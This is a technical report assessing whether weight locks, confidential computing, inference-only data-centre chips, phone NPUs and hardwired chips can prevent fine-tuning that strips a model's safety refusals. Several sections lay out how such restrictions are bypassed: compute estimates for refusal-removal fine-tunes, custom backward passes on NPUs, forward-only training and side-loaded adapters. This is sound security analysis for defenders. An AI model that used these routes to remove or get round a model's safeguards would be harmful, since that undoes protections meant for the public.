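A hard lock scrambles the weights so that they are useless without the right chip. The strongest version uses a physical unclonable function, a feature that varies randomly from chip to chip because manufacturing is never perfectly even. For example, when a chip powers on, each cell of one common type of memory settles at 0 or 1, and the pattern differs between chips. The chip can correct for the few cells that change between starts and turn the pattern into a key whenever it needs one. Clifford and colleagues cite earlier work that found such patterns in Nvidia GPUs,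 random enough to make guessing the key hopeless.

The scrambling was tested on a small image classifier. With the right key, the classifier kept its accuracy of 95.4%. With a wrong key, it scored 10%, the same as random guessing among ten categories.

Other chip features make weaker keys. One test measured how many clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. The result has at most about a million possible values, few enough for an attacker to try them all, and two different GPU models gave the same value. A key like that ties an AI model to a type of chip, so anyone who buys a chip of that type can unlock the model.

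A soft lock lets the model run on other hardware, but slowly or badly. In one version, the developer trains the model to work normally but fail if someone compresses it to suit a different chip. For one image classifier locked this way, setting a quarter of the weights to zero cut accuracy from 93% to 10%. But because the lock is trained into the model, further training can weaken it, just as it can weaken a model's refusals. In some tests, about five passes over the training data undid most of the damage, while in others the model never fully recovered. A user can also imitate the missing hardware in software, which roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights.

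Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks is secure on its own. They also assume that the attacker has the scrambled file but not the authorised chip. A customer who owns the chip doesn't fit that assumption, and if the chip is an ordinary GPU, the customer may be able to read the unscrambled weights from its memory. A chip-specific key therefore helps prevent fine-tuning mainly when it is part of a protected processor. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes this combination for consumer devices, with licensed weights tied to a single device.

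Building the weights into the circuit is the most extreme way to tie them to a chip, because the chip then has no weights file to copy. The developer still has the original file, which a thief could take instead.

### How much of this works for the largest models

The speed penalty from confidential computing is no longer a serious obstacle. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1–3% for inference on well-configured Nvidia B200 GPUs, although poor configurations lost 30–40%. Nvidia's own tests on a model with 397 billion weights found losses of 1–7.5%, depending on the workload. Both have a commercial interest in confidential computing, but their results are broadly consistent. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) also found a fairly stable difference in speed with confidential computing on and off, and the larger of its two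 models reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests with it on.

Model size is more of a constraint. Nvidia's current Blackwell servers can link up to eight GPUs in one protected group. Eight B200s have nearly 1.5 TB of usable memory, based on Asad and Grunseid's figure of 183 GB each. A model with 2.8 trillion weights would fit only if compressed to about four bits per weight, which would take 1.4 TB and leave little room for anything else. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* states that the newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a whole rack of GPUs, which would remove much of this limit.

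These systems are harder to run in production than to demonstrate, and Gekker and colleagues call the gap "substantial". Operators have to manage keys across many machines and deal with security incidents without seeing inside the protected area. Microsoft is working with OpenAI on production systems, and Amazon with Anthropic, so the gap may well narrow.

There is much less public evidence about how secure the protection is. Asad and Grunseid measured its overhead but did not test whether it works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how the system operates from scattered sources, because Nvidia doesn't publish full specifications.

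Researchers have broken protected processors by physical attack, and Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attack among the things its protection doesn't cover. This is a serious gap because an inference-only chip could help most when customers run a model on their own server or phone, which is also when an attacker has the best access to the chip.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's security levels call for protected processors that resist physical attack for the models whose theft would be most dangerous. Gekker and colleagues report estimates that tamper resistance that could withstand a well-resourced government would take 18 months to four years to develop. They think the complete secure weight module is probably several years from production.

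Until then, the strictest proposals rely more on securing buildings and networks than on special chips. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would keep the weights on isolated networks, each within a single facility, and cap how fast data can leave. If the cap were one megabyte a second, copying a trillion-weight model at 16-bit precision would take about 23 days, which would give defenders time to notice. The standard allows fine-tuning inside these networks, so it protects the weights without restricting what the chips can do, but it doesn't help with models stored on phones.

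### Is it enough to make copying expensive?

One reply is that the protection doesn't have to be perfect, because most people who would misuse a model have little money or skill and will give up if copying the weights takes a laboratory. Clifford and colleagues similarly defend soft locks as a way to deter casual misuse.

The reply is wrong because not every misuser has to break the protection personally. As with altering a very large model, one person can do it and share the result with everyone else. *CloakLM* notes that anyone with stolen weights can reuse, fine-tune or serve them at negligible extra cost. Giving each chip its own key doesn't help once someone has extracted the readable weights from one chip, because those weights will run on any suitable hardware.

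Suppose a lock stops 99.5% of attempts to break it, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 39% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 1,000. A model inside millions of phones could easily attract 1,000 attempts, while a model on a few dozen guarded servers might not. The lock therefore has to stop the most capable person willing to publish the weights, who may be a hobbyist doing it for the challenge or a criminal selling copies.

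Still, making copying expensive has some value. The people most able to extract weights may not want to share them. A government that steals a model to use against its rivals has good reason to keep it secret, so ordinary misusers would not benefit. The theft could still do great harm. Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer expects models that are very good at finding software flaws to give defenders a lasting advantage, but warns that this advantage would reverse "overnight" if the weights leaked (Clinton, 2026). A lock that eventually fails can also help, because breaking it adds little danger once equally capable models are freely available.

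Secrecy also doesn't stop people from copying what a model can do. In distillation, someone collects many of a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. US security agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The imitation may be worse than the original, but whoever trained it has its weights and can fine-tune them freely.

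No inference chip can rule out distillation, because the chip is designed to produce answers. Gekker and colleagues suggest limiting how much detail the answers reveal and watching for suspicious patterns of requests, but they consider distillation an open problem for many uses. Monitoring is harder on a customer's own server, where the developer can't see the requests, so the chip or its approved software would have to do it.

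## Data-centre chips designed for inference

The inference chips that data centres can buy today are far less restrictive than the secure weight module. Any weakness they have at training is a side effect, and its extent depends on what the designers left out. They all have the main circuits that training needs, because the backward pass, like inference, is mostly matrix multiplication.

### What the makers say about training

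In April 2026 Google announced two versions of its AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). The TPU 8t is for training and the TPU 8i is for inference, but the division is not strict. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both chips "can run various workloads", and the same software works on both. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) write in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that both "support the full AI lifecycle".

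Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has separate chip lines called Trainium and Inferentia. AWS (2024) said that its software supports "training and deploying models" on Trainium and Inferentia2 machines, but did not say which machines could do which. In its documentation, AWS describes Inferentia as "purpose-built for high-performance inference workloads" and lists training examples only for Trainium. Yet Inferentia2 and the first Trainium share a processor core and software, as Rand pointed out in a 2023 blog post that AIPressRoom republished. AWS's newest part for faster inference, Trainium3SR, is named after the training line, as Dotson (2026) reported in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*.

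Groq, a start-up, built its processors around a small amount of very fast on-chip memory. Before any specialisation, its engineers described a system of up to 10,440 of these chips as suitable for "both training and inference" (Abts, Kimmell and colleagues, *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning*, 2022). Nvidia licensed the design in December 2025, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026). By August 2026, Nvidia had its own version, Groq 3 LPX, in full production. It sells LPX for inference and offers its Rubin GPUs for training.

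Sohu, from the start-up Etched, is another specialised inference chip. In a March 2026 *Summary* of its work on verifying AI agreements, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, considered Sohu and Groq's chips together. It judged that they would probably be inefficient at pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, "if they work at all", though a determined state might manage to use them anyway. This is an informed guess rather than a test result, and it doesn't cover fine-tuning.

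### What designers change

Google's two chips make a useful comparison because the same company designed them at the same time. These are the figures that Gupta and Mugazambi give:

| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Speed of main memory | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| Fast memory on the chip | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 12.6 quadrillion | 10.1 quadrillion |
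| Most chips in one closely linked group | 9,600 | 1,152 |

The TPU 8i, the inference chip, has a third more main memory than the training chip. Full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-weight model needs 128 GB, so it would fit on a single TPU 8i and leave 160 GB for activations.

Groq's design trades memory capacity for speed. Each Groq 3 chip has only 500 MB of fast memory, according to Nvidia, but reads it at 150 TB/s, about 17 times the speed of the TPU 8i's main memory. AWS has also taken this approach with Trainium3SR, which *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (Schilling, 2026) describes as an SRAM chip. SRAM is the usual kind of fast on-chip memory.

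So little memory is an obstacle on one chip, but Nvidia sells Groq 3 in racks of 256 chips, with 128 GB in total. Full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-weight model would fill the whole rack before counting activations. Training an adapter would need much less memory. The frozen weights would fill 32 chips, and even a very large adapter would bring the total to only 54. Each rack can also have up to 8 TB of slower memory attached. In general, a system with too little memory to train an adapter will struggle to run the model at all.

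Computing speed isn't much of an obstacle either. A Groq 3 chip has about 1/25th of the computing performance of a Rubin GPU, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026), but a full rack can reach 315 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. At only 1% of that speed, the arithmetic for fine-tuning on ten million tokens would take about two and a half minutes.

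**Precision.** Inference often works well with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, and circuits for short numbers are smaller and faster. But low precision no longer distinguishes inference chips from training chips, since Google's training chip also computes in 4 bits. Training still requires longer numbers for the weights being updated, though the matrix multiplications can use short ones. Fine-tuning with an adapter may require the extra length for only a few million numbers, few enough for the server's ordinary processor to update.

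**Fixed order of operations.** Groq's compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, fixes every calculation and data transfer before the model runs. Most chips leave some of these choices, such as which data to fetch next, until the model is running. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* describes Groq's approach as trading flexibility for predictable timing.

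A schedule set by the compiler need not prevent training, because a training step can be as predictable as inference, with the same operations in the same order each time. The compiler would have to produce a different schedule, but the chip could stay the same. Groq 3 has units that transpose data, which is useful for the backward pass because it multiplies by transposed weight matrices. None of this shows whether Nvidia's compiler would accept a backward pass. A chip would be much harder to repurpose if its circuits fixed the order of operations, because a new program then couldn't send gradients back through the layers.

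**Links between chips.** Inference chips still have these links because large models have to run across many chips that exchange results for every token. Each Groq 3 chip has 96 links, and Google doubled the link bandwidth of its inference chip from the previous generation. The TPU 8i works in smaller groups than the 8t, which matters for pre-training a frontier model but hardly matters for fine-tuning. A full group of 1,024 active chips has about 295 TB of memory, enough to fully fine-tune a model with 18 trillion weights, not counting the memory needed for activations.

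For an ordinary customer, missing software may be the biggest obstacle. If the maker's tools can't compile a backward pass, somebody has to write one, which takes skill and time. But AWS and Google both provide low-level programming tools that let customers write their own operations, and Google also offers direct access to the hardware. A maker could withdraw that access and allow only approved programs, but, as with confidential computing, that restriction would work just as well on a chip designed for training.

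None of these changes clearly prevents fine-tuning, though together they could make it a serious engineering project on a chip like Groq 3. An operator using Groq 3 as Nvidia intends wouldn't need to fine-tune on it, because they would already have GPUs that can train, with the model loaded on them. Nvidia designed LPX racks, which hold the Groq chips, to work beside racks of Rubin GPUs. The GPUs read the user's prompt and handle attention, while the Groq chips do other parts of the work for each new token.

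### MIRI's assessment of inference-only chips

If countries agreed to ban large training runs, each would want to know that the others were complying. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered inference-only chips as one way to check. A data centre would need little inspection if its chips were useless for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of manufacturing such chips as medium and estimated that it would take one to four years.

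MIRI did not think existing chips were good enough to prevent training. Citing Rand's post about Inferentia, it said that owners could probably repurpose some inference chips for training without significant effort. Others might already be too inflexible to be useful for training, but a state that wanted to cheat would work hard to get round the limits. By March 2026 the market for inference chips had grown, and MIRI still held that a chip would need to be explicitly designed to prevent training.

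Scher and Thiergart wanted to make large training runs impractically slow, and in discussing another mechanism they gave a hundredfold slowdown as an example of what would be enough. A slowdown of that size affects large and small jobs very differently:

| Job | At normal speed | 100 times slower |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on 64 examples | Under 4 minutes of A100 time | About 6 hours |
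| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model on ten million tokens | Just over an hour of A100 time | About 4½ days |
| Training run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 A100s | About 3 months | About 26 years |

A chip could do everything MIRI wants and still allow fine-tuning, because no AI developer would wait 26 years to train a model, but plenty of people would wait six hours to remove its safeguards. Making the 64-example job take most of a year on hardware equivalent to one A100 would require a slowdown of about 100,000-fold. A chip that inefficient at training would be close to one that can't train at all, which is much harder to guarantee on programmable hardware.

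### Limiting the links between groups of chips

Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about a limit that doesn't require new AI chips. They rated its feasibility as high and thought it could be ready in under two years. A data centre would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128. Chips in the same group could exchange data at full speed, 400 gigabits a second or more, but the connection between groups would carry only about one megabit a second. Special network equipment would enforce the limit, and inspectors could check it through visits and security cameras without seeing any code or weights.

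The idea relies on training sending far more data between groups of chips than inference does. For text inference, a group only has to receive and send tokens, which are very small. In a typical large training run, each group works on different text, and the groups have to combine their gradients after every step. There is one gradient per weight, so each group sends and receives about as much data as the whole model contains.

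Scher and Thiergart compared the bandwidth needed for training and inference with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly with groups of 128 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The model's gradients take up about 810 GB at 16-bit precision, and each training step lasted about 6.2 seconds, so each group would need to send and receive about 131 GB a second. Inference would need at most about 85 KB a second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

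Researchers have found ways to train across slow connections, so the real gap is smaller. Scher and Thiergart assumed that groups could exchange gradients a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold, which cuts the bandwidth required to about 13 MB a second. One megabit a second (125 KB a second) is enough for inference but about a hundred times too slow even for this more efficient training.

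With the connection limited to this speed, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days, so operators would need occasional periods at full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Models that produce images or video might be unable to send their outputs. Further progress in distributed training could force inspectors to tighten the limit.

A more basic problem with the bandwidth limit as a defence against fine-tuning is that a fine-tune that fits inside one group doesn't have to exchange gradients with any other. A group of 128 H100s has about 10 TB of memory, and full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 6.5 TB plus activations. At the training speed Scher and Thiergart use, one group processes 131,072 tokens every 6.2 seconds and would get through ten million tokens in about eight minutes. The training text would arrive at about 45 KB a second, well within the limit. A 35 MB adapter,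 the size of the one Hu and colleagues trained for GPT-3, could leave through the slow connection in under five minutes.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that well-chosen limits would probably hinder "smaller training" very little, which is an advantage for their purpose.

Making the groups smaller wouldn't prevent fine-tuning. A group has to be large enough to run the model, and training an adapter takes only slightly more memory, so almost any group that could serve a model could also fine-tune it.

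### Is the line between training and inference fading?

Even if designers could build a good inference-only chip, their customers might not want it. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning after pre-training. The model writes many answers to a problem. A program or another model then scores them, and a training step makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, and it can account for much of the computation.

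Google designed the TPU 8i partly for this work. Gupta and Mugazambi describe it as "optimized for post-training", the stage that includes reinforcement learning, and Burke (2026), in *Google Splits Its TPU Line to Enter the Era of Agentic Silicon*, also says it targets both inference and reinforcement learning. Chips that write the answers must often load a fresh copy of the weights as training changes them, so a chip that resisted changes to its weights would be a poor fit.

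Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that models increasingly gain ability at inference, by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times, sometimes using about as much compute as a small training run. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that does more work at inference. Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the compute used in training could similarly shift to generating synthetic data, which their limit on links wouldn't slow.

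Some research models make inference even harder to distinguish from training because they update part of their own weights as they process input, which researchers call test-time training. A chip that ran these models well would have to calculate and store weight changes during ordinary use. A chip that blocked all weight updates couldn't run them, which would limit its usefulness if they became common.

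It's also hard to tell from outside which kind of work a chip is doing. Ansari reports that software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy when cloud users cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against users trying to evade it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a cheater might disguise training as inference by accepting a 20% loss of speed.

However much inference reinforcement learning involves, it changes the model only when something updates the weights, and a chip that can't update weights or load an adapter can't do that step. But the market is pushing chipmakers towards inference chips that take part in training, so a strict inference-only chip is unlikely to appear unless somebody asks for one.

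Removing support for the backward pass wouldn't be enough either. Some training methods use only forward passes, trying small changes to the weights and moving towards those that help. These methods are usually much less efficient, but a small fine-tune can still be practical. To rule out fine-tuning, a chip would have to prevent users from changing the weights or adding an adapter by any method.

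## AI processors in phones and laptops

Most new phones and many laptops contain a small processor used almost only to run AI models. Manufacturers usually call it a neural processing unit (NPU). It is also called an edge accelerator because it runs models on the user's device, at the edge of the network, rather than in a data centre. Apple has included one, the Neural Engine, in its chips since 2017, and over two billion Apple devices now have it.

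NPUs are closer to being inference-only than the data-centre chips are. Their makers' software runs models but offers little or no training, and the Neural Engine's compiler writes the weights into the program. NPUs are also in devices that users own, where chip design matters most. This makes them a good test of whether inference-only hardware resists fine-tuning in practice. In 2026, two research projects trained models on these chips despite the limits of the makers' software.

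### How a model gets onto an NPU

An NPU consists mainly of circuits for matrix multiplication. The Neural Engine calculates in 16-bit numbers, uses no power when idle, and leaves the device's main processor (CPU) and graphics processor (GPU) free for other work.

An app can't run a model on Apple's Neural Engine from a file of weights alone. A compiler first translates the model into the chip's instructions, replacing any operation the chip lacks with one it has. InfoQ (2026) reported that Core AI, Apple's newest software for running models, can compile them before they reach the user's device so that they load almost instantly, and can run them on the CPU, GPU or Neural Engine. On the Neural Engine, the compiled program contains the weights as constants, which suits inference but makes training awkward.

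Makers have had little reason to support anything other than inference. A request to a phone's model takes seconds, while a training run can take hours, heat the phone and drain its battery. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) shows how this has shaped the software, based on an August 2026 examination of the source code of eleven programs that run or train models. All eleven can save space by storing weights in a compressed form, arranged in the order that the forward pass reads them. The backward pass reads the same matrices in the other direction, so it needs separate code to be fast.

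Only one of the eleven had fast, working code for this, and its developers had added it the month before. MLX, Apple's toolkit for its own chips, also had some, but it gave wrong results. Nobody had noticed, because no training run or test had ever used it.

### Training on Apple's Neural Engine

No public software supported training a language model on the Neural Engine when Kumaresan (2026) set out to do so in *Orion*. Apple's main public route to the chip was then Core ML, which automatically assigns each part of the work to a processor. Kumaresan says that Core ML doesn't support training. Geyko and colleagues list it as able to train uncompressed weights, but they don't say that it can do so on the Neural Engine. In *Core ML RIP?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer now recommends Core AI for generative models. In Apple's *Coding Intelligence, Machine Learning & AI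 Group Lab* (2026), the company's engineers point developers to MLX, which uses the GPU, for training on the device.

Kumaresan bypassed the public software and trained a model with 110 million weights for 1,000 steps in 22 minutes on a Mac Studio desktop. An earlier project had run forward and backward passes on the Neural Engine, but its training broke down after one step. Kumaresan traced the failure to three bugs. In one, intermediate results grew past 65,504, the largest number the 16-bit format can hold.

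The Neural Engine did only part of each training step. It ran the forward pass through the model's layers and the backward multiplications that carry gradients from one layer to the next. The CPU calculated the loss and the gradient for each weight, ran the optimiser, and kept the copy of the weights that training updated.

After every training step, the software had to put the new weights back into the compiled programs. Kumaresan's first version recompiled 60 of them each time, which took 4,200 milliseconds, compared with about 900 for the training itself. The compiler also failed after about 119 compilations, so the software had to restart itself after each step. The second version replaced only the weight data stored with the compiled instructions. This took 494 milliseconds and cut the time for 1,000 steps from about 85 minutes to 22.

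Only Apple's software keeps the weights fixed, because they are in storage that the computer can rewrite. For small devices, some chip designers propose storing the weights in read-only memory, which the computer could not rewrite.

Kumaresan's experiment is still a long way from fine-tuning a capable model. It trained a tiny model from scratch on simple stories, and Kumaresan says training a useful model would take thousands of steps. The loss fell from 12.3 to about 9 (the paper gives both 8.9 and 9.6). Guessing evenly among the model's 32,000 tokens would score about 10.4, so the model had learned very little. The slower method reached 6.2 in the same number of steps. Kumaresan attributes the difference to the order of the training text, but that is a large difference for data order to explain, and the faster method may have a flaw.

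An 8-billion-weight model is 73 times larger than the one in Kumaresan's run. Fine-tuning it on ten million tokens would take roughly 860 times as many operations as that whole run, or about eight and a half days at the same speed. If the time to replace the weights grew in proportion to their number, replacing them would add 36 seconds to every step.

An adapter would avoid that delay because the original weights don't change. Kumaresan designed a way to feed an adapter to the Neural Engine as an input, alongside the text, so the user can swap adapters without recompiling. The method works for individual parts of a model, but Kumaresan had not yet connected it to a complete one.

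### Adapters for larger models

Seven months later, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues trained adapters for models of 2 to 4 billion weights on two Android phones with Qualcomm chips (*First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, 2026). They divided the work much as Kumaresan had. The NPU did all the large multiplications by the frozen weights, and the CPU did the rest, including every update to the adapter.

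The phones' inference software supported only the forward multiplication. Zheng and colleagues wrote the backward one, which reads the weights the NPU already holds for inference. The limit was therefore in the software, and a small team could remove it.

Number formats were a harder problem. Qualcomm's circuit also gives its results in 16 bits, so small gradients can round to zero and large ones can overflow. Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by scaling each row of numbers before the multiplication and reversing the scaling afterwards. The error in the gradients also depended on the precision of the stored weights. In one 4-billion-weight model, the error was about 9% with 16-bit weights and 19% with 8-bit weights. With 4-bit weights it was 98%, which made the gradients useless. Keeping the most sensitive layers at 16 bits and the rest at 8 brought the error back to just under 10%.

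Low precision is not a reliable safeguard, though. Geyko and colleagues used a phone's GPU to train useful adapters on a different model with 4-bit weights.

With an external cooler, the phones Zheng and colleagues tested took around eight hours to train an adapter for the 4-billion-weight model on 1.5 million tokens. On a film-tagging test, adapters trained on the phones scored within about one percentage point of adapters trained on a desktop GPU. Without the cooler, one phone had to pause 81 times in just over three hours to avoid overheating, and averaged 27 tokens a second. At that rate, a pass over 64 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 40 minutes. Such slow training might put off a company that wants to train on millions of tokens, but removing safeguards takes far fewer.

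Laptop NPUs can do some of the work of training too. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2025 project by Rösti and Franz that moved training's matrix multiplications onto AMD's NPU.

### Training with forward passes alone

People could still use the forward-only training methods mentioned earlier, even if a maker found a way to stop them from adding the backward multiplication.

The best-known is MeZO, which Malladi and colleagues published in 2023. The training program changes all the trainable numbers by tiny random amounts, runs the model and records the loss. It then makes the opposite changes and runs the model again. If w stands for the trainable numbers, z for the random direction, ε for the size of the change and L for the loss, the slope in that direction is approximately

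g = [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / 2ε

The program then moves w a short distance along z, in whichever direction lowers the loss, and repeats the process with a new z.

Zheng and colleagues describe three later methods that adapt the idea to phones. FwdLLM (2024) uses forward passes to fine-tune one model across many devices. MobiZO (2025) and MobiEdit (2026) run forward-only updates through phones' inference software.

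The main advantage of fine-tuning without a backward pass is that it needs less memory. The chip doesn't have to store activations, gradients or running averages, so full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight model would take about 16 GB, the same as inference, instead of 128 GB. The saving is smaller with an adapter, which already removes most of the gradients and averages and leaves mainly activations. These can still take up a lot of memory on a phone. In Geyko and colleagues' tests, training an adapter for a 3-billion-weight model on 256-token texts took 4.7 GB when the phone stored every activation and 2.4 GB when it recomputed most of them.

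The price is slow learning. Each pair of forward passes measures the slope in only one random direction, while a backward pass gives the slope for every trainable number at once. Zheng and colleagues compared the two approaches on the film-tagging test, running MeZO on a desktop GPU:

| Model | Accuracy before training | Best with forward passes alone | With backward passes, on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
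| Qwen3.5-2B | 31.8% | 37.9% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.9% | 37.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.2% | 34.8% | 61.1% |

Training with backward passes took 478 steps. MeZO needed 5,000 steps for its best result on Qwen3.5-2B, and it did no better after 10,000. On Llama-3.2-3B, its gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

These results suggest that forward-only training is a poor way to teach a model a new task, but they are weaker evidence about safeguards. Zheng and colleagues didn't test refusals, which ordinary fine-tuning can remove with very few examples, so removing refusals may be easier than teaching a model to tag films. A chip designer couldn't safely assume that forward-only training would fail. But few people would choose it on a phone, because the same phone has better options.

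### The GPU in the same device

Phones and laptops also contain a GPU, which can train adapters without the NPU. Tether's *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* (2025) reports doing this on phone GPUs designed by Qualcomm, Arm and Apple. When Zheng and colleagues tried a later version of Tether's software on their two phones, it ran at only 4 to 5 tokens a second and often crashed. Their own NPU system was 13 to 19 times faster.

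Geyko and colleagues had more success with the GPU of an iPhone 17 Pro. They trained an adapter for a 3-billion-weight model on about 640,000 tokens in 1.7 hours, using just under half of a full charge. They also trained film-tagging adapters for 100 users on the phone, and these adapters scored within one percentage point of ones trained on a server. Repairing the faulty code in MLX, Apple's toolkit, had made training about 1.5 times as fast, and MLX now includes the repair.

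Heat roughly halved the phone's training speed within the first half-hour or so. Apple's operating system closed the app whenever it used more than about 6 GB of the phone's 12 GB of memory, so an 8-billion-weight model could train on texts of 256 tokens but not 512. The system also blocked background apps from using the GPU, so the screen had to stay on during training.

These limits make training slow and awkward, but Apple set most of them to keep its phones responsive and cool. They apply equally to harmful fine-tuning and any other demanding app. A maker that wanted to prevent training on a phone would have to restrict the GPU and CPU as well as the NPU, and proposals for use-restricted chips often exempt consumer devices. Even with all three restricted, an owner who can read the model's weights could train an adapter on another machine and copy it to the phone, so the NPU's limits give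 the safeguards almost no protection.

### Controlling which adapters a device loads

A device maker can restrict which adapters its built-in model will load, rather than trying to prevent their training. This restriction works whether an adapter was trained on the phone or on a rented GPU.

Apple, Google and Microsoft all supply a language model with their operating systems, and each has handled adapters differently.

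Apple let outside developers adapt the built-in model in version 26 of its operating systems. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, any member of its developer programme who accepted the terms could download a toolkit that included the model's files. They could then train an adapter on a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or on a Linux machine with a GPU. Developers needed Apple's permission to release an app with an adapter, but not to train one or test it themselves. Each adapter worked with only one version of the model, so developers had to retrain it whenever Apple updated the model.

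The permission requirement limited who could distribute an adapter to the public, but it did not stop developers from altering the model for private use. Apple told developers to evaluate their own adapters for safety, so permission to release one was not evidence that anyone else had tested it.

Apple has since closed this route. The toolkit doesn't work with version 27, and according to a reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, another thread on Apple's forum, the company dropped support for adapters as of that version. The reply gives no reason.

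Gemini Nano, Google's model for Android phones, runs inside a system service called AICore, which takes requests from apps and returns answers. In 2024 Google told developers that they could supply their own adapter. Google's current documentation, *Gemini Nano*, no longer mentions this and shows adapters inside AICore, managed by the system. It doesn't ban outside developers from loading an adapter, but it describes no way for them to do so.

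Google itself trains adapters for particular features, such as summarising text, when its tests show they are needed (Android Developers Blog, 2025). *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) says that Google includes safety examples in this training to stop the adapter from weakening the model's refusals.

**Microsoft.** Phi Silica, which runs on the NPU in some Windows laptops, is the most open of the three. Microsoft provides a toolkit that developers can use to train adapters for it. Microsoft says apps need special authorisation or a token to use the model, but in late 2025 its *Windows AI API troubleshooting* recommended experimental releases that did not require a token.

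Apple and Google also keep some safeguards outside the model's weights. Apple's built-in model can refuse requests itself, and a separate moderation model checks both prompts and answers and can also refuse. Google filters prompts and answers too. An adapter that removed the model's trained refusals would leave these checks in place, as long as the user could reach the model only through the system's own software.

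All of these controls apply only to the built-in model. Muntenescu and Gaymond (2026), in *Gemini Nano on device*, say that AICore completely contains Gemini Nano, but they direct developers who want a custom model to a different Google product. Apple likewise offers Core AI for models that developers have trained or downloaded. Somebody who wants a phone model without safeguards can therefore run an altered open-weight model instead of Gemini Nano. Gemma 4, whose weights Google publishes, has the same architecture as Gemini Nano.

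Control over loading could matter more for a private model that was much better than anything available for download, but it would depend on keeping the weights secret, as any limit on the deployment chip does. Today's built-in models provide little evidence of how well that would work, because few people have had much reason to attack the controls. Google's models are three to four gigabytes, according to Gaymond, and comparable open models are free.

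## Chips with the model built into the circuit

A hardwired chip fixes the model's weights physically, which rules out full fine-tuning on the chip. No NPU or data-centre inference chip does this. On a phone's NPU, for example, only software keeps the weights fixed, and a determined programmer can replace them.

The model's behaviour can still change, though, because the best-known hardwired chip and several published research designs also contain a small rewritable memory for adapters.

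### How weights become part of a chip

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer, it shines light through a patterned plate, called a photomask, to mark out where the transistors or wires will go. Mask-programmed read-only memory (ROM) stores data in one of these patterns. At each point in a grid, the mask either includes a connection or leaves it out, and the chip reads the result as a 1 or a 0. The chip cannot add or remove these connections after it is made.

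ROM is also compact. *TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a chip design for small devices, reports that ROM needs one transistor per bit, while rewritable SRAM needs six. This leaves room to put every weight next to the circuit that uses it, so the chip no longer spends most of its energy fetching weights. Designers pursue these chips mainly for speed and efficiency, and do not list protecting safeguards among their aims.

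*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) describes a chip with no weight memory, in which each weight has its own arithmetic circuit. A general multiplier has to handle any two numbers, but the circuit for a weight of 0.375 only has to add a quarter of the input to an eighth of it. By Li's count, this takes 16 logic gates instead of 250.

A third method puts the weights in the wires that run above the transistors. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to gpt-oss 120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. The model's weights are 4-bit numbers, so each has one of 16 values. To produce one output, a typical layer multiplies 2,880 inputs by 2,880 weights and adds up the products. Liu and colleagues' chip runs a wire from each input to one of 16 groups, depending on the input's weight. It adds up the inputs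 in each group and multiplies each total once by that group's weight. If inputs a, b and c all have a weight of 3, then 3a + 3b + 3c is the same as 3(a + b + c). The wire's destination sets each input's weight, so the chip doesn't store the 3 beside each input.

### Taalas's HC1

In February 2026, Taalas, a Toronto start-up, announced the HC1, a chip with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model built in. The chip immediately began running a public chatbot and an online service for developers. AMD has since agreed to buy Taalas, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026).

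The HC1's main attraction is speed. Bajic's company announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, reports 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, nearly ten times the best alternative. Taalas ran those tests itself, but anyone can roughly check the speed using the public chatbot, from which heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports almost 16,000 tokens a second.

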